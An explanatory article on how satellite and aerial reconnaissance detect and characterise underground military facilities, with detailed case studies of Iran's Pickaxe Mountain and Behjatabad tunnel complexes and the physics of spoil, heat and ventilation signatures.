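# Underground and hardened facilities as concealment from overhead reconnaissance

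## What overhead reconnaissance sees and what burial hides

An underground facility is any occupied or equipped space built below ground, from a shallow missile bunker to a factory deep inside a mountain. States dig them to hide weapons plants, command posts and missile bases and to protect them from bombs. Germany moved much of its V-2 rocket production underground during the Second World War to escape Allied bombing, according to the U.S. Army manual *Subterranean Operations* (2019). A later wave of digging came after the 1991 Gulf War convinced many governments that precision-guided weapons could destroy almost anything above ground, according to *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall et al., 1999), a report by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the U.S. government.

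Other states monitor underground sites mostly through overhead reconnaissance, which is observation from satellites or aircraft. The usual sensors cannot image a room under tens of metres of rock, so analysts rely on signatures, the traces that digging and running a site leave on the surface, such as heat, traffic or piles of excavated stone. Since the early 2020s, researchers who study limits on AI development have asked whether a state could run a large cluster of AI chips underground without other states noticing.

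### The sensors

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites have a resolution of 0.3 m in black and white and 1.2 m in colour, according to *Detecting shallow subsurface anomalies with airborne and spaceborne remote sensing* (Morley, Mather and colleagues, 2025), a review of 113 papers. At 0.3 m, a ten-metre lorry is about thirty pixels long, and an uncovered portal, the surface entrance of a tunnel, is easy to make out. Satellites this sharp photograph only the places their operators point them at. Planet, an American company, images the whole Earth every day with its SuperDove satellites, but in pixels about 3 m across. Analysts often use the daily images to find the week in which something changed and a sharper image to work out what it was. Governments fly sharper cameras but do not publish their resolution. All of these cameras need daylight and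 a clear sky, and light does not penetrate beyond the surface of rock.

Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat the ground radiates, so they work at night. Their images are much coarser from orbit than from low-flying aircraft. The thermal instrument on the American Landsat 9 satellite has a resolution of about 100 m, and the satellite passes over the same spot every 16 days, which suits monitoring farmland better than monitoring single buildings.

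A warm room deep underground hardly shows through its roof. Heat takes roughly L²/κ to spread through a thickness L of rock, where κ, the rock's thermal diffusivity, is around one millionth of a square metre per second, so it takes almost thirty years to spread through 30 m. Even after the rock has warmed through, a very wide room kept 20 °C hotter than the ground above would leak less than 2 watts through each square metre of surface. That would warm the surface by perhaps a fifth of a degree, less than the change caused by a passing cloud. The heat that reveals a buried site leaves it in exhaust air or cooling water.

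Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records how strongly the ground reflects them. It combines the echoes collected along the satellite's path into one sharp image, and it works in darkness and through cloud. Morley and colleagues list several commercial systems with resolutions of 1 m or better, among them TerraSAR-X, ICEYE and Capella. The European Sentinel-1 satellites have coarser resolution, but each repeats its track every 12 days, which makes their images convenient for detecting changes at a site over time. Microwaves a few centimetres long penetrate damp soil by centimetres and very dry sand by a few metres at best. Radar can also detect slight sinking of the ground over a new tunnel, but it is still measuring the surface.

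Satellites and aircraft also intercept radio transmissions. Interception can locate a transmitter and show when it is busy, but it can't show the room where the operator sits. States publish so little about their listening satellites that there are no figures to compare with those for cameras and radar. Rock weakens radio signals so much that the U.S. Army warns its soldiers to expect very limited wireless contact inside an underground facility or between it and the surface. A bunker's occupants have the same problem, so they need an antenna at the surface or a cable to one somewhere else. Satellites can't intercept messages that travel only by cable.

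The depth of real military sites makes them even harder to detect from overhead. Morley and colleagues' review found that the man-made features in the published literature are usually 1 to 10 m deep and rarely deeper than 50 m, and that researchers find many of them through side effects such as stressed crops, disturbed soil or sinking ground. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a US National Academies study of a proposed nuclear bomb that would burrow before exploding, puts many command complexes and missile tunnels at depths of 100 to 400 m, most of them less than 250 m. The two ranges barely overlap, but the comparison somewhat understates what sensors can detect, because archaeology accounts for 38% of the papers in the review and defence for only 11%, and the best military results stay secret.

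### Ways of building underground

The simplest method is cut-and-cover, in which crews dig an open pit, build in it and bury the roof. According to the National Research Council, many such structures have the equivalent of less than 3 m of concrete over them and serve tactical purposes such as sheltering artillery or missile launchers. The Council and the U.S. Army both draw the line between shallow and deep facilities at 20 m of overburden, the thickness of soil or rock above the room. While the pit is open, a satellite can record almost everything an architect's plan would show, including the number of rooms, their size and the thickness of the walls. But the pit looks like any other large building site, with the same bulldozers and dump trucks, so it is hard to know that it deserves a closer look. The Council describes a shallow biological weapons store under 7 m of compacted soil inside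 a civilian bioproducts complex, and someone who saw that pit open might well have taken it for a basement.

Tunnelling into a hillside gives depth quickly because the cover grows as the tunnel goes in. Under a slope of 30 degrees, a level tunnel 200 m long ends beneath about 115 m of rock. Crews usually drill, blast and clear the broken rock in repeated cycles; tunnel-boring machines work more smoothly but are rare and expensive. Satellites cannot image the rooms at any stage, but they can record the portal, the access road and the spoil, the excavated rock that is usually dumped nearby. The working site can look like a mine, and the U.S. Army notes that builders sometimes haul the spoil away to prevent anyone from using it to estimate the tunnel's size. One missile tunnel in the Council's examples has only two entrances, in a remote valley 30 km from the nearest town, with 120 m of rock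 and soil over the working area.

In flat country, builders sink a vertical shaft or dig a long ramp instead of tunnelling into a hillside. A shaft disturbs little ground, but all the rock, and later every person and machine, has to pass through one narrow opening, and the hoisting gear above it is visible from overhead during construction. A slab can close the opening afterwards. Large sites often combine methods. The Council describes a reserve command post under 400 to 700 m of quartzite, with two horizontal entrances and a shaft capped in reinforced concrete.

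Converting an old mine into an underground facility avoids most of the digging. The Homestake gold mine in South Dakota has about 600 km of tunnels, some roughly 2,400 m deep, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Going Deep*. Part of it has become a physics laboratory since the mine closed in 2001. An analyst looking at a converted mine sees roads, portals and waste heaps that are decades old and have an innocent explanation. Renewed power and traffic at a closed mine might stand out.

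Digging from inside an existing building leaves even less to photograph. The Council found that potential US adversaries were increasingly putting bunkers in the basements of city buildings, and it describes a two-level national command post under a six-storey army headquarters, with hospitals, schools and embassies within a kilometre. In Gaza, too, tunnel entrances are typically inside civilian buildings, according to the U.S. Army's *Subterranean Operations: Israeli Defense Force Lessons from Gaza*, and Israeli forces combine several kinds of sensor to find them. Hand-dug tunnels need no heavy machinery and displace little earth, so they are easy to hide from aircraft, but they are shallow, slow to dig and far too small for a factory.

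### What a watcher wants to know

Happer and colleagues separate detection, which is finding a site, from characterisation, which is working out what a known site is for, how it is laid out and whether it is running. For continued monitoring, it helps to split characterisation into purpose and state, since a site's purpose seldom changes but its state can change in a week. An analyst then has three questions to answer: whether there is a site, what it is for and what state it is in now.

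During construction, the hardest thing to hide about an underground site is its existence. A large excavation takes months or years and needs roads, machines and somewhere to put the rock. Detection gets harder once the crews leave. The U.S. Army notes that states built many of their underground systems decades ago and that the signs of construction are long gone. Builders may also put a structure over the portal or plant vegetation around the vents. Old imagery therefore remains valuable, because an image taken during excavation can settle a question that no current image could.

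Burial is best at hiding what a site is for. Analysts can judge the function of a surface building from its shape, its pipes and stacks, and the equipment that lorries deliver, but a hillside with two portals could hold missiles, a headquarters or centrifuges. Happer and colleagues judged that overhead sensors may help to find a facility and gauge the surface activity around it, but "do not readily yield information concerning the function of the facility". In their comparison of methods, imaging from aircraft or satellites shows a site's entrances and shape. Several techniques that detect machinery directly need a sensor nearby, within about 100 m for tapping power lines and within a kilometre for detecting ground vibration. They concluded that no single piece of information is unambiguous and that analysts have to combine technical and human sources.

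Analysts can judge whether a site is operating from what goes in and comes out. The U.S. Army uses the word umbilicals for the power lines, air vents, water pipes, cables and roads that connect a facility to the outside, and most facilities cannot function without them. Many of these remain exposed after burial, but some sites hold enough supplies and generating capacity to run for long periods on their own, so a working plant may look much like an abandoned one. Frequent images are more useful than sharp ones for judging activity. One excellent photograph can establish that a tunnel exists, but it takes a series of ordinary ones to show that lorries arrive regularly, and that evidence goes out of date once the pictures stop.

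### Hiding and surviving

Many underground sites are no secret, though people tend to speak of burial as concealment. *Underground Facilities, Geologic and Structural Considerations in the Construction*, an encyclopedia article, gives the name and location of Site R, a US government bunker inside Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania. President Truman authorised the bunker and workers completed it in the early 1950s, according to the article. It exists to keep a government working through an attack. China's Xishan command centre, which also dates from the 1950s, has support and communications buildings above ground. US analysts quoted in Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) read it as an effort to improve the odds of surviving a war. Cost can also be a reason to build underground. A 1998 National Research Council workshop looked at underground space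 for protecting critical infrastructure because, beyond a certain level of threat, strengthening a surface building may cost more than putting it underground.

A metre of soil blocks a camera as completely as 300 m of granite does, so nearly all the depth of a deep site is there for protection. An analyst can therefore infer from depth alone that the builder expected an attack. Hardening, the strengthening of a site with depth, concrete and blast doors, also makes the site more difficult to hide, since deeper rooms mean longer tunnels, more spoil and a longer period of visible work. Even when a site's location is known, concealing its layout helps protect it, because an attacker who does not know where the rooms are has a harder time hitting them. Fordow, Iran's uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, lost its secrecy in 2009 but still had the rock above it for protection.

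### How many there are

The usual estimate of 10,000 underground facilities worldwide dates from June 1998. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2002), which became public through leaked excerpts, traces it to a Defense Science Board task force that counted more than 10,000. About 1,100 of them were known or suspected strategic sites, meaning that they housed leaders, top-level command posts, ballistic missiles or weapons of mass destruction. By the time of the review, the Defense Intelligence Agency had raised the count of known or suspected strategic sites to over 1,400, and more than 70 countries were using underground facilities for military purposes.

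The National Research Council repeated the total in 2005, again from the Defense Intelligence Agency, but applied it to "hard and deeply buried targets", which include strengthened bunkers above ground. One chapter gives it as the number of known or suspected targets worldwide, and another as the number in the territory of potential US adversaries. The National Security Archive's *Underground Facilities* (2013), an expanded edition of a collection of declassified US documents first posted in March 2012, says more cautiously that there "may be more than 10,000". The U.S. Army was still writing "over 10,000" in 2019, in a passage that also covers urban transport tunnels. The total is a rough order of magnitude, since it stayed the same for two decades while its definition changed.

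The Council estimated that about 20 percent of the total, or some 2,000 sites, were strategic. The known number of strategic sites was growing by about 10 percent a year, which the Council attributed more to discovery than to new construction. If that is right, US intelligence in the mid-2000s was finding more than a hundred strategic sites a year that it had previously missed.

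## Signs of construction: spoil, tunnel entrances, roads and guards

Tunnelling crews work in much the same order everywhere. They grade a road to the hillside, set up a yard for machines and explosives, cut a portal and blast the tunnel, dumping the spoil nearby. They line the tunnel with concrete as it lengthens. Towards the end they fence the site, and they may flatten the spoil or cart it away. Each stage marks the ground differently, so an analyst with a dated series of images can often tell how far the project has progressed.

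Commercial satellites have photographed every stage of construction so far at Pickaxe Mountain in central Iran. The granite peak, Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Persian, stands 2 km south of Natanz, the country's largest uranium enrichment site. Crews started work there in 2020 and were still building in the summer of 2026. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the Natanz workshop where Iran assembled centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. On 8 September Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, announced that work had begun on a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to the American-funded broadcaster Radio Farda. Analysts therefore had the unusual advantage of knowing the site's declared purpose and rough location before there was much to photograph. The images are useful for learning what construction looks like, but they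 are weak evidence of whether anyone would have found the site without the announcement.

### Roads, yards and portals

A new road is usually the first sign of construction, because loaded lorries need firm ground and a gentle gradient. In a desert, the freshly scraped surface is paler than the weathered ground beside it, so the road shows up even in a coarse image. A road alone proves little, since farmers, miners and power companies also build them, but a wide graded road that stops at a bare slope is more suspicious.

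The first sign of construction at Pickaxe Mountain was a support yard. In autumn 2020 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-profit that has long followed Iran's nuclear programme, reported that a gunnery range near Natanz had apparently become a construction support area in the first half of September. It saw almost no other work in the mountains, according to Iran Watch's *Looking for Evidence of the Construction of Iran’s New Centrifuge Assembly Plant*. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that satellite images from October showed work on a road running south from Natanz towards what analysts took for a former firing range.

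A tunnelling yard also needs electricity, from a power line or a row of diesel generators, and somewhere to keep explosives. Crews store explosives well away from people and other buildings, often behind a bank of earth, so a small isolated enclosure at the end of its own track is a fairly good sign of drilling and blasting. Quarries and mines also have such enclosures.

To start the tunnel, crews cut a trench into the slope until they reach rock strong enough to support a roof. The trench and the steep face at its end are easy to see from directly overhead, but the opening is visible only from the side. In *Iran Is Moving Key Facility at Nuclear Site Underground, Satellite Images Show* (2020), Koettl found that by 9 December 2020, three months after Salehi's announcement, two entrances were visible on either side of a ridge, along with excavation and two regraded roads. The ridge looked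 big enough to hold a building the size of the wrecked workshop.

Later counts of the entrances differ. Albright and Burkhard (2022) counted three portals and a possible fourth in March 2022. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted four in 2023, two on the east side and two on the west. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) counted five in October 2025, including a southern one that seemed to be out of use, with a bank of earth in front of it. Some of the difference reflects new digging, and some probably reflects what each analyst counted as a separate entrance.

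### Counting vehicles

In 2021, researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation tried to track the workforce at Iran's Natanz nuclear site by using vehicles as a proxy for workers. Software from Orbital Insight, an American image-analysis company, counted vehicles in 84 satellite images from May 2018 to May 2021, according to Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory*. The researchers monitored the car park outside the main plant and the construction yard to the south. The satellite company BlackSky also took part, and the closest analysis covered mid-2020 to early 2021, according to *Nuclear site under construction in Iran* (2021), an announcement from Janes, which published the study.

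The researchers dated the start of work to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, which fits Salehi's announcement of 8 September. The number of vehicles rose ninefold over the next three months, then fell in the spring of 2021. Crews had also hardened the roads and built a new car park. From these signs, Allison Puccioni, an imagery analyst at the Stanford centre, judged that most of the facility was complete. She expected the fitting-out to take another 18 months to two years.

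The rise in parked vehicles is convincing because it was large and matched an independent date. The fall was harder to interpret. The 84 images cover three years, an average of one every 13 days, and each shows a single moment. Fewer parked vehicles could mean that the digging was over, that it had paused, or that the crews were parking elsewhere. CSIS later used radar analysis to date the end of heavy construction to April 2024, three years after the car park emptied.

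### What a spoil heap measures

The James Martin Center measured each of the four entrances at about 6 m wide and 8 m high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023), an Associated Press report. To dig one kilometre of tunnel with those dimensions, a crew has to remove

6 m × 8 m × 1,000 m = 48,000 cubic metres of rock.

Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because there are gaps between the pieces. Engineers call the ratio of the two volumes the swell factor. At a factor of 1.5, a kilometre of tunnel dug through 48,000 cubic metres of solid rock produces about 72,000 cubic metres of spoil, or 6,000 loads for a 12-cubic-metre dump truck. A crew that blasted forward 3 m twice a day would finish the kilometre in about five and a half months and send out some 36 truckloads a day.

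Spread 10 m thick, the 72,000 cubic metres would cover 7,200 square metres, about the area of a football pitch. That is about 72 pixels in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are 10 m across, so anyone with an internet connection could watch such a heap grow. *Natanz spoil piles*, an online animation, shows three years of growth at the site near Natanz.

An analyst reverses this calculation to estimate the tunnel's length from the spoil heap. A sharp image shows the heap's outline, and its thickness comes from the length of its shadow or from two images taken at different angles. The analyst also needs the shape of the slope underneath, usually from an elevation map made before work began. Dividing the heap's volume by the swell factor and then by the tunnel's cross-section gives the length. The estimate is sensitive to each step. If the analyst takes the heap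 to be 12 m thick when it is really 10 m, the error adds 200 m to the estimated length. The swell factor is also uncertain, because it differs between rocks and heaps settle with age. For the same heap, a factor of 1.3 would give about 1,150 m of tunnel and a factor of 1.7 about 880 m.

Some of the rock in a spoil heap may not have come from a tunnel. Albright and Burkhard noticed in 2022 that one heap at Pickaxe Mountain was growing quickly because crews were grading a road and clearing ground for a possible fourth portal. Crews also take rock from heaps to bury entrances or build up roads. An estimate from a single late image can therefore be too high or too low, and a series of images beginning at the start of the project is much more reliable.

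Even an exact figure for the volume of rock removed would not show a facility's layout, such as whether it has one big room or a dozen small ones. A hall 240 m long, 20 m wide and 10 m high produces 48,000 cubic metres of rock, the same as a kilometre of tunnel with a cross-section of 48 square metres. The hall could hold rows of centrifuges, while the tunnel would be better suited to storing missiles.

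### From length to depth

The overburden above a level tunnel follows from its length and the steepness of the hill. Under an even slope,

overburden = length of tunnel × tangent of the slope angle.

A level tunnel that runs 200 m into a 25-degree slope ends under 200 × tan 25°, or about 93 m, of rock. On a real mountain, an analyst would use an elevation map instead of assuming an even slope. If the tunnel's length is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the size of the spoil heap and then calculate the depth.

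The James Martin Center published the first depth estimate for Pickaxe Mountain based on satellite imagery. Its analysts used the size of three spoil mounds, two on the west side and one on the east, and other satellite data to estimate that Iran was building 80 to 100 m underground. News reports now usually give this figure.

CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a study from September 2026, objects that the volume of spoil contains no information about depth, because crews produce the same amount whether they drive a tunnel horizontally, upward or downward. A 200 m tunnel with the dimensions above yields 9,600 cubic metres of solid rock in any direction. In the 25-degree example, the end of the tunnel lies under about 113 m of cover if the tunnel falls by one metre in every ten, a gradient that lorries can manage, and about 73 m if it rises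 at the same rate. The 40 m difference is twice the width of the James Martin Center's range.

The objection has less force against estimates based on the mountain's shape. If a ridge has portals on both sides, an analyst can draw a straight line between them on a map and read off the height of the ground above it. A passage joining them can't stray far from that line without steep ramps, although the crews may have dug rooms below it. According to the Institute, the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain probably run under the highest peak, and the halls will be deeper than Fordow's. Its report *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) also estimates that the mountain has room for much more floor space than the lost workshop had. But the mountain only limits how much Iran could dig there. The spoil is a better guide to how much it has dug, so an analyst needs both.

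The cover over a room depends on how far the ground rises above the tunnel floor, not on the mountain's height above sea level. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post compared Pickaxe Mountain, at 1,608 m, with the mountain over Fordow, at about 960 m, and suggested that the extra 650 m could mean greater protection. But a tall peak on a high plateau may provide no more cover than a low one beside a valley.

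### Concrete, fences and missed deadlines

When spoil heaps stop growing, the main digging is probably over. The heaps at Pickaxe Mountain hardly changed between November 2021 and May 2022, and Albright and Burkhard concluded that excavation was largely complete. They also saw a probable concrete-mixing plant, and earlier images had shown probable equipment for shotcrete, the concrete that crews spray onto rock walls to hold them together. At two of the portals, crews had built long extensions out from the mountainside. By May they had covered one of these with earth, and a buried extension appears in new images only as a mound.

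Water was running out of one of the eastern portals in November 2021 and again in May 2022. Albright and Burkhard suspected that the builders had run into an unexpected problem. Three years later, the water was still running and the portal was unfinished.

Analysts have tended to forecast completion too early. Puccioni's estimate pointed to 2023. Albright and Burkhard thought in 2022 that the site could begin operating that same year, and in April 2025 the Institute expected Iran to finish the complex in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 it judged that the facility was not yet operational (Albright, *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). Analysts dated the start of work to within about two weeks, but the earliest forecast of completion was wrong by at least three years. The start is easier to date because it changes the surface, while most of the finishing happens inside. Lining a wall and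 installing a machine look alike from orbit, and the builders can change their plans without moving any spoil.

Analysts have also read a new fence as a sign that a site will soon be used. Albright and Burkhard (2025) report in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* that by the end of March 2025 crews were levelling a strip around the foot of the mountain and putting up wall panels from the north and the east, with a gap remaining in the west. The crews had built culverts for rainwater and dug trenches that could hold cables for lights and cameras. The strip was wide enough for a second barrier. Albright and Burkhard thought the wall implied that Iran expected to start operating the site relatively soon, though they noted that the roads into the tunnels were still unpaved.

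*Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) reports that the wall was complete by 22 September 2025 and that crews were adding a fence behind it. Nearly a year later, the tunnels still did not look ready for use. A barrier is good evidence that the owner values a site, but this one did not reliably indicate when the site would open. A barrier also does little to stop a prepared intruder until it has lights, cameras, towers and patrols.

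The wall encloses a second tunnel complex, smaller and separate from the first, which the Institute first revealed in 2007. It looked dormant for more than a decade, and activity resumed slowly from about 2020. Its two entrances have guard buildings and movable roadblocks, and in August 2025 crews were covering the entrances with thick concrete slabs and then soil. Iran has never let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, see inside. The Institute thinks Iran probably built it as an emergency store for uranium or centrifuge equipment, but 18 years of satellite images have not confirmed this.

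### Did the work speed up?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites but left Pickaxe Mountain alone. Analysts disagreed about whether construction there then sped up. The Washington Post reported in September that work had increased. According to Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site*, images showed dump trucks, trailers, about 1.2 km of new wall since the end of June, and an eastern entrance covered with fresh dirt and rock. CSIS compared images from 30 June and 30 September and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction. Albright and colleagues looked at the same months and saw the late stages of a project already under way before the war, with no expansion or acceleration. They criticized the Post's headline and opening for going beyond its evidence.

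Everyone agreed that there was a new wall and a buried portal, but they disagreed about the pace of work. Two images taken three months apart cannot settle that, because they show only what changed in one quarter. To show that work sped up, an analyst also needs the change in earlier quarters, counted the same way.

It was just as uncertain whether crews were still digging. In November 2025 the Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) described tunnel construction as apparently near its end. A month later the Post and the American television programme Frontline reported evidence of continued tunnelling, according to *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025).

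### Six years of change detection

The September 2026 CSIS study covers a longer period than the earlier comparisons. It applies change detection to six years of Sentinel-1 radar images and Sentinel-2 optical images of five points at Pickaxe Mountain and the roads between them. Sentinel-1's pixels are too coarse to show a lorry, but a computer can compare each pixel's brightness from one date to the next. Flat, undisturbed desert reflects little of the radar pulse back to the satellite and looks dark, while buildings, walls and graded roads usually look brighter. The study also uses the optical images to measure the amount of bare soil.

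Measuring both the radar signal and the area of bare soil lets analysts distinguish kinds of work that they would confuse using only one. When crews cut a road or open a trench, the radar signal changes and the area of bare soil grows. When vehicles, materials or hard surfaces cover ground that crews cleared earlier, the radar signal rises and the area of bare soil shrinks.

CSIS found three phases of activity at the site. Construction was heavy from 2020 to April 2024, with large changes in bare soil as crews built the roads. Apart from the changes of late 2025, the site was then comparatively quiet until January 2026, which supports the Institute's side of the earlier argument. From January 2026 the radar signal rose along every road at once and near the portals, while bare soil decreased. CSIS read this as heavier use of the site without new excavation.

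Sharper images from 9 July and 9 August 2026 supported that reading. They showed new concrete on the roads and around the portals, and stronger protection at the southern and eastern entrances than in September 2025. Crews had also flattened spoil heaps and removed some of the rock, which is typical of a project that has moved from digging to building. The main Natanz plant, a rough control, showed no change, so a regional cause such as the weather is unlikely to explain the surge.

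The study's evidence is strongest on when and where the ground changed and weaker on traffic, because it includes no count of lorries. Radar brightness also depends on roughness, slope and moisture, and smooth new concrete can look dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite. Without the July and August images, it would have been hard to distinguish traffic from resurfacing. CSIS also describes the size of the surge inconsistently. It says in one passage that road activity in 2026 is higher than in any other period in the site's history, and in another that it is the highest since the initial construction.

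Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war, according to *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, a Wall Street Journal article by Norman, Peled and Ward (2026). CSIS wrote that its images could neither confirm nor refute this. It doubted that Iran was already enriching uranium there, because construction was continuing, security inside the site had not tightened and it had seen only construction vehicles. It said that to learn more, analysts would need to study the site's activity day by day and establish a pattern of life.

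According to the Israeli account, the transfer took place in the autumn of 2025, months before the surge, so the surge is not evidence that it happened. Radar showed little change that autumn, but a modest number of lorries on an existing road would hardly alter the brightness of a pixel, so the transfer could still have taken place.

The Institute also saw smaller vehicles and vehicles with closed roofs near the entrances, which CSIS did not. It reported in February 2026 that these had appeared over the previous two months, alongside the dump trucks and cement mixers, and suggested that Iran was fitting out the interior. It still thought the site was not ready, because it could find only one probable ventilation shaft, with power lines, and doubted that this was enough to support enrichment.

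Construction traffic continued into the summer. The Institute saw vehicles on the roads to the western portals in late June, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another Washington think tank. On 26 November President Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" in the area, according to Cook's *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026). If so, visible work slowed at some point after the August image. Trump may have been relying on classified imagery, but he gave no dates, and a lull outside the portals could mean that the project had paused, that work had moved indoors or that the tunnel was finished.

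### Behjatabad

The newest Iranian site came with no announcement. Behjatabad lies in mountains about 62 km from both Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Ben Tzion Macales, a researcher in Israel, was the first to spot the work in satellite images, according to Gooya News' *یک سایت زیرزمینی بزرگ و مشکوک در حال ساخت در اصفهان* (2026), a report in Persian. The Institute published a chronology on 25 November 2026. Cook's article and The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* together give these dates:

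- 7 to 12 December 2025: crews begin clearing land for an entrance and administrative area.
- January 2026: a new road links that area to the place where the tunnels will be.
- April 2026: excavation is visible, and a tunnel is taking shape on the eastern edge.
- June 2026: a western tunnel appears, and work has spread to other parts of the site.
- 24 November 2026: at least four tunnel entrances are active. There are security checkpoints and an apparent store for explosives, and crews have begun an outer barrier.

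The first date comes from Sentinel-2, which photographs most places on land about every five days. The ground was intact on one pass and partly cleared on the next, so the date is about as precise as those satellites allow. Macales counted five entrances and the Institute counted at least four active ones, which is consistent if one of the five was idle.

The Institute called the pace of construction at Behjatabad unusual. Crews there reached a fourth portal and started the outer wall in less than twelve months, while at Pickaxe Mountain the fourth portal took more than a year and a half and work on the outer wall took more than four years to start. Clearing at Behjatabad began before the American and Israeli campaign of February 2026, so the campaign cannot be the original reason for the project, though Macales thinks the work sped up after the attacks.

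The planned barrier would enclose about 12,000 acres (49 square kilometres), nearly twenty times the area inside the wall at Pickaxe Mountain. It would be at least about 25 km long, the circumference of a circle with that area. The underground rooms are not necessarily twenty times as large, because a perimeter in mountains tends to follow passes, ridges and roads, and may take in much empty ground to keep people away from the portals.

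Almost a year passed between the first clearing and the Institute's chronology, and the December images were in a free public archive the whole time. Governments may have noticed earlier and kept quiet. Outside government, the delay was probably due more to inattention than to image resolution, because few people look closely at a valley with no known facility. James Crawford, the founder of Orbital Insight, once informally estimated that examining pictures of the whole Earth every day would take eight million analysts.

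The purpose of Behjatabad is still unknown. The Institute thinks that missiles or other major weapons systems are possible, given the security, the speed of the work and Iran's practice at other sites, and it has not ruled out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, told Newsweek that it could be a new missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, because its location and tunnel entrances resemble those of other bases, but that it was too early to be sure. Lair's argument is more specific than the Institute's, since every sensitive project has guards and is built quickly. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) notes that the images do not establish the site's purpose or any link to the nuclear programme. The Institute plans to publish more images and a fuller assessment, according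 to Stephen N R's *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026).

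## Signs of operation: air, heat, power, water and communications

If Iran completes Behjatabad, the dump trucks will leave and analysts will have to judge the site by the vents, power lines, pipes, cables and roads that connect it to the surface. Almost all the electricity that machines use underground ends up as heat, which operators must remove as fast as it is produced or the rooms will become too hot to work in. They can stockpile food and fuel for months, but they cannot store heat for nearly as long.

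### Heat and air

The heat that a stream of air removes depends on how much air passes through and how much it warms on the way:

heat removed = air density × specific heat × volume flow × temperature rise.

Air weighs about 1.2 kg per cubic metre, and warming one kilogram by one degree takes about 1,005 joules. To remove 1 MW, roughly the average demand of 800 American homes, with a 15-degree rise, fans have to move

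1,000,000 W ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 55 cubic metres of air a second.

At 10 m/s, that flow needs an opening of about 5.5 square metres, or a round shaft 2.6 m across. The same volume of fresh air must enter elsewhere, often through the portal. A hundred people need only about one cubic metre of fresh air a second, so at any site with much machinery, heat determines the size of the ducts.

Cooler exhaust is harder to detect but requires more airflow. If the air warms by only 5 degrees, the fans have to move 166 cubic metres a second. The builders must then either triple the area of the shaft or push three times as much air through the original one, which takes about 27 times the fan power because power rises with the cube of the flow.

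Rock absorbs some of the heat, though less and less as time passes, because the layer next to the room warms up and insulates the cold rock behind it. For a flat wall at a constant temperature, the heat entering each square metre is

flux = k × ΔT ÷ √(π × κ × t),

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity, ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than undisturbed rock, κ is the diffusivity and t is the time in seconds since the room warmed up. With a conductivity of 3 W/mK, a diffusivity of 1.2 millionths of a square metre per second and walls 20 degrees warmer than the rock, the flux after a year is about 5.5 W per square metre. A surface of 10,000 square metres, equal to about 360 m of tunnel with the dimensions at Pickaxe Mountain, then absorbs 55 kW, or about a twentieth of a 1 MW load. Heat also spreads sideways around a narrow tunnel, which roughly doubles the figure for one 10 m across.

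The rock can absorb heat much faster over short periods. The same 10,000 square metres could absorb a megawatt for two or three days before the walls warmed by 20 degrees. A command post could therefore shut its vents during an attack, but a factory that runs all year needs them.

### Finding the vents

A vent is a small target for a thermal satellite. One Landsat pixel covers about 10,000 square metres, so a 5.5-square-metre opening 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings raises the pixel's average temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree, and the instrument can detect differences of about half a degree at best. The British company SatVu says its HotSat-1 satellite, launched in 2023, has pixels as small as 3.5 m and works by day and night. The same opening would fill almost half of one such pixel and raise its average temperature by nearly 7 degrees. SatVu has also published an image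 that distinguishes the active parts of an American data centre from the dormant ones.

Those figures assume that warm material is visible to the satellite. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use, so they mostly record the heated concrete or metal around an exhaust. A hood over the vent, or an outlet in the side of a cliff, hides much of that warm surface from above.

Warm exhaust also makes the view behind it shimmer, as air does over a hot road. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer on the ground several kilometres away could see this with simple optics if the landscape behind the vent was much farther away. When a satellite looks down, however, the ground is only a few metres behind the plume. By their estimate of how strongly the air bends light, the ground would appear to shift by about 3 mm, a hundredth of the finest detail that a telescope with a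 one-metre mirror can resolve from 500 km.

Underground air is often damp as well as warm. In *Detection of abandoned mines/caves using airborne LWIR hyperspectral data*, Shen and Roettiger (2012) used an aircraft sensor that divides infrared radiation into many narrow bands. They found that absorption by water vapour helped to distinguish openings from their surroundings, but wanted further work to establish how widely the method applies.

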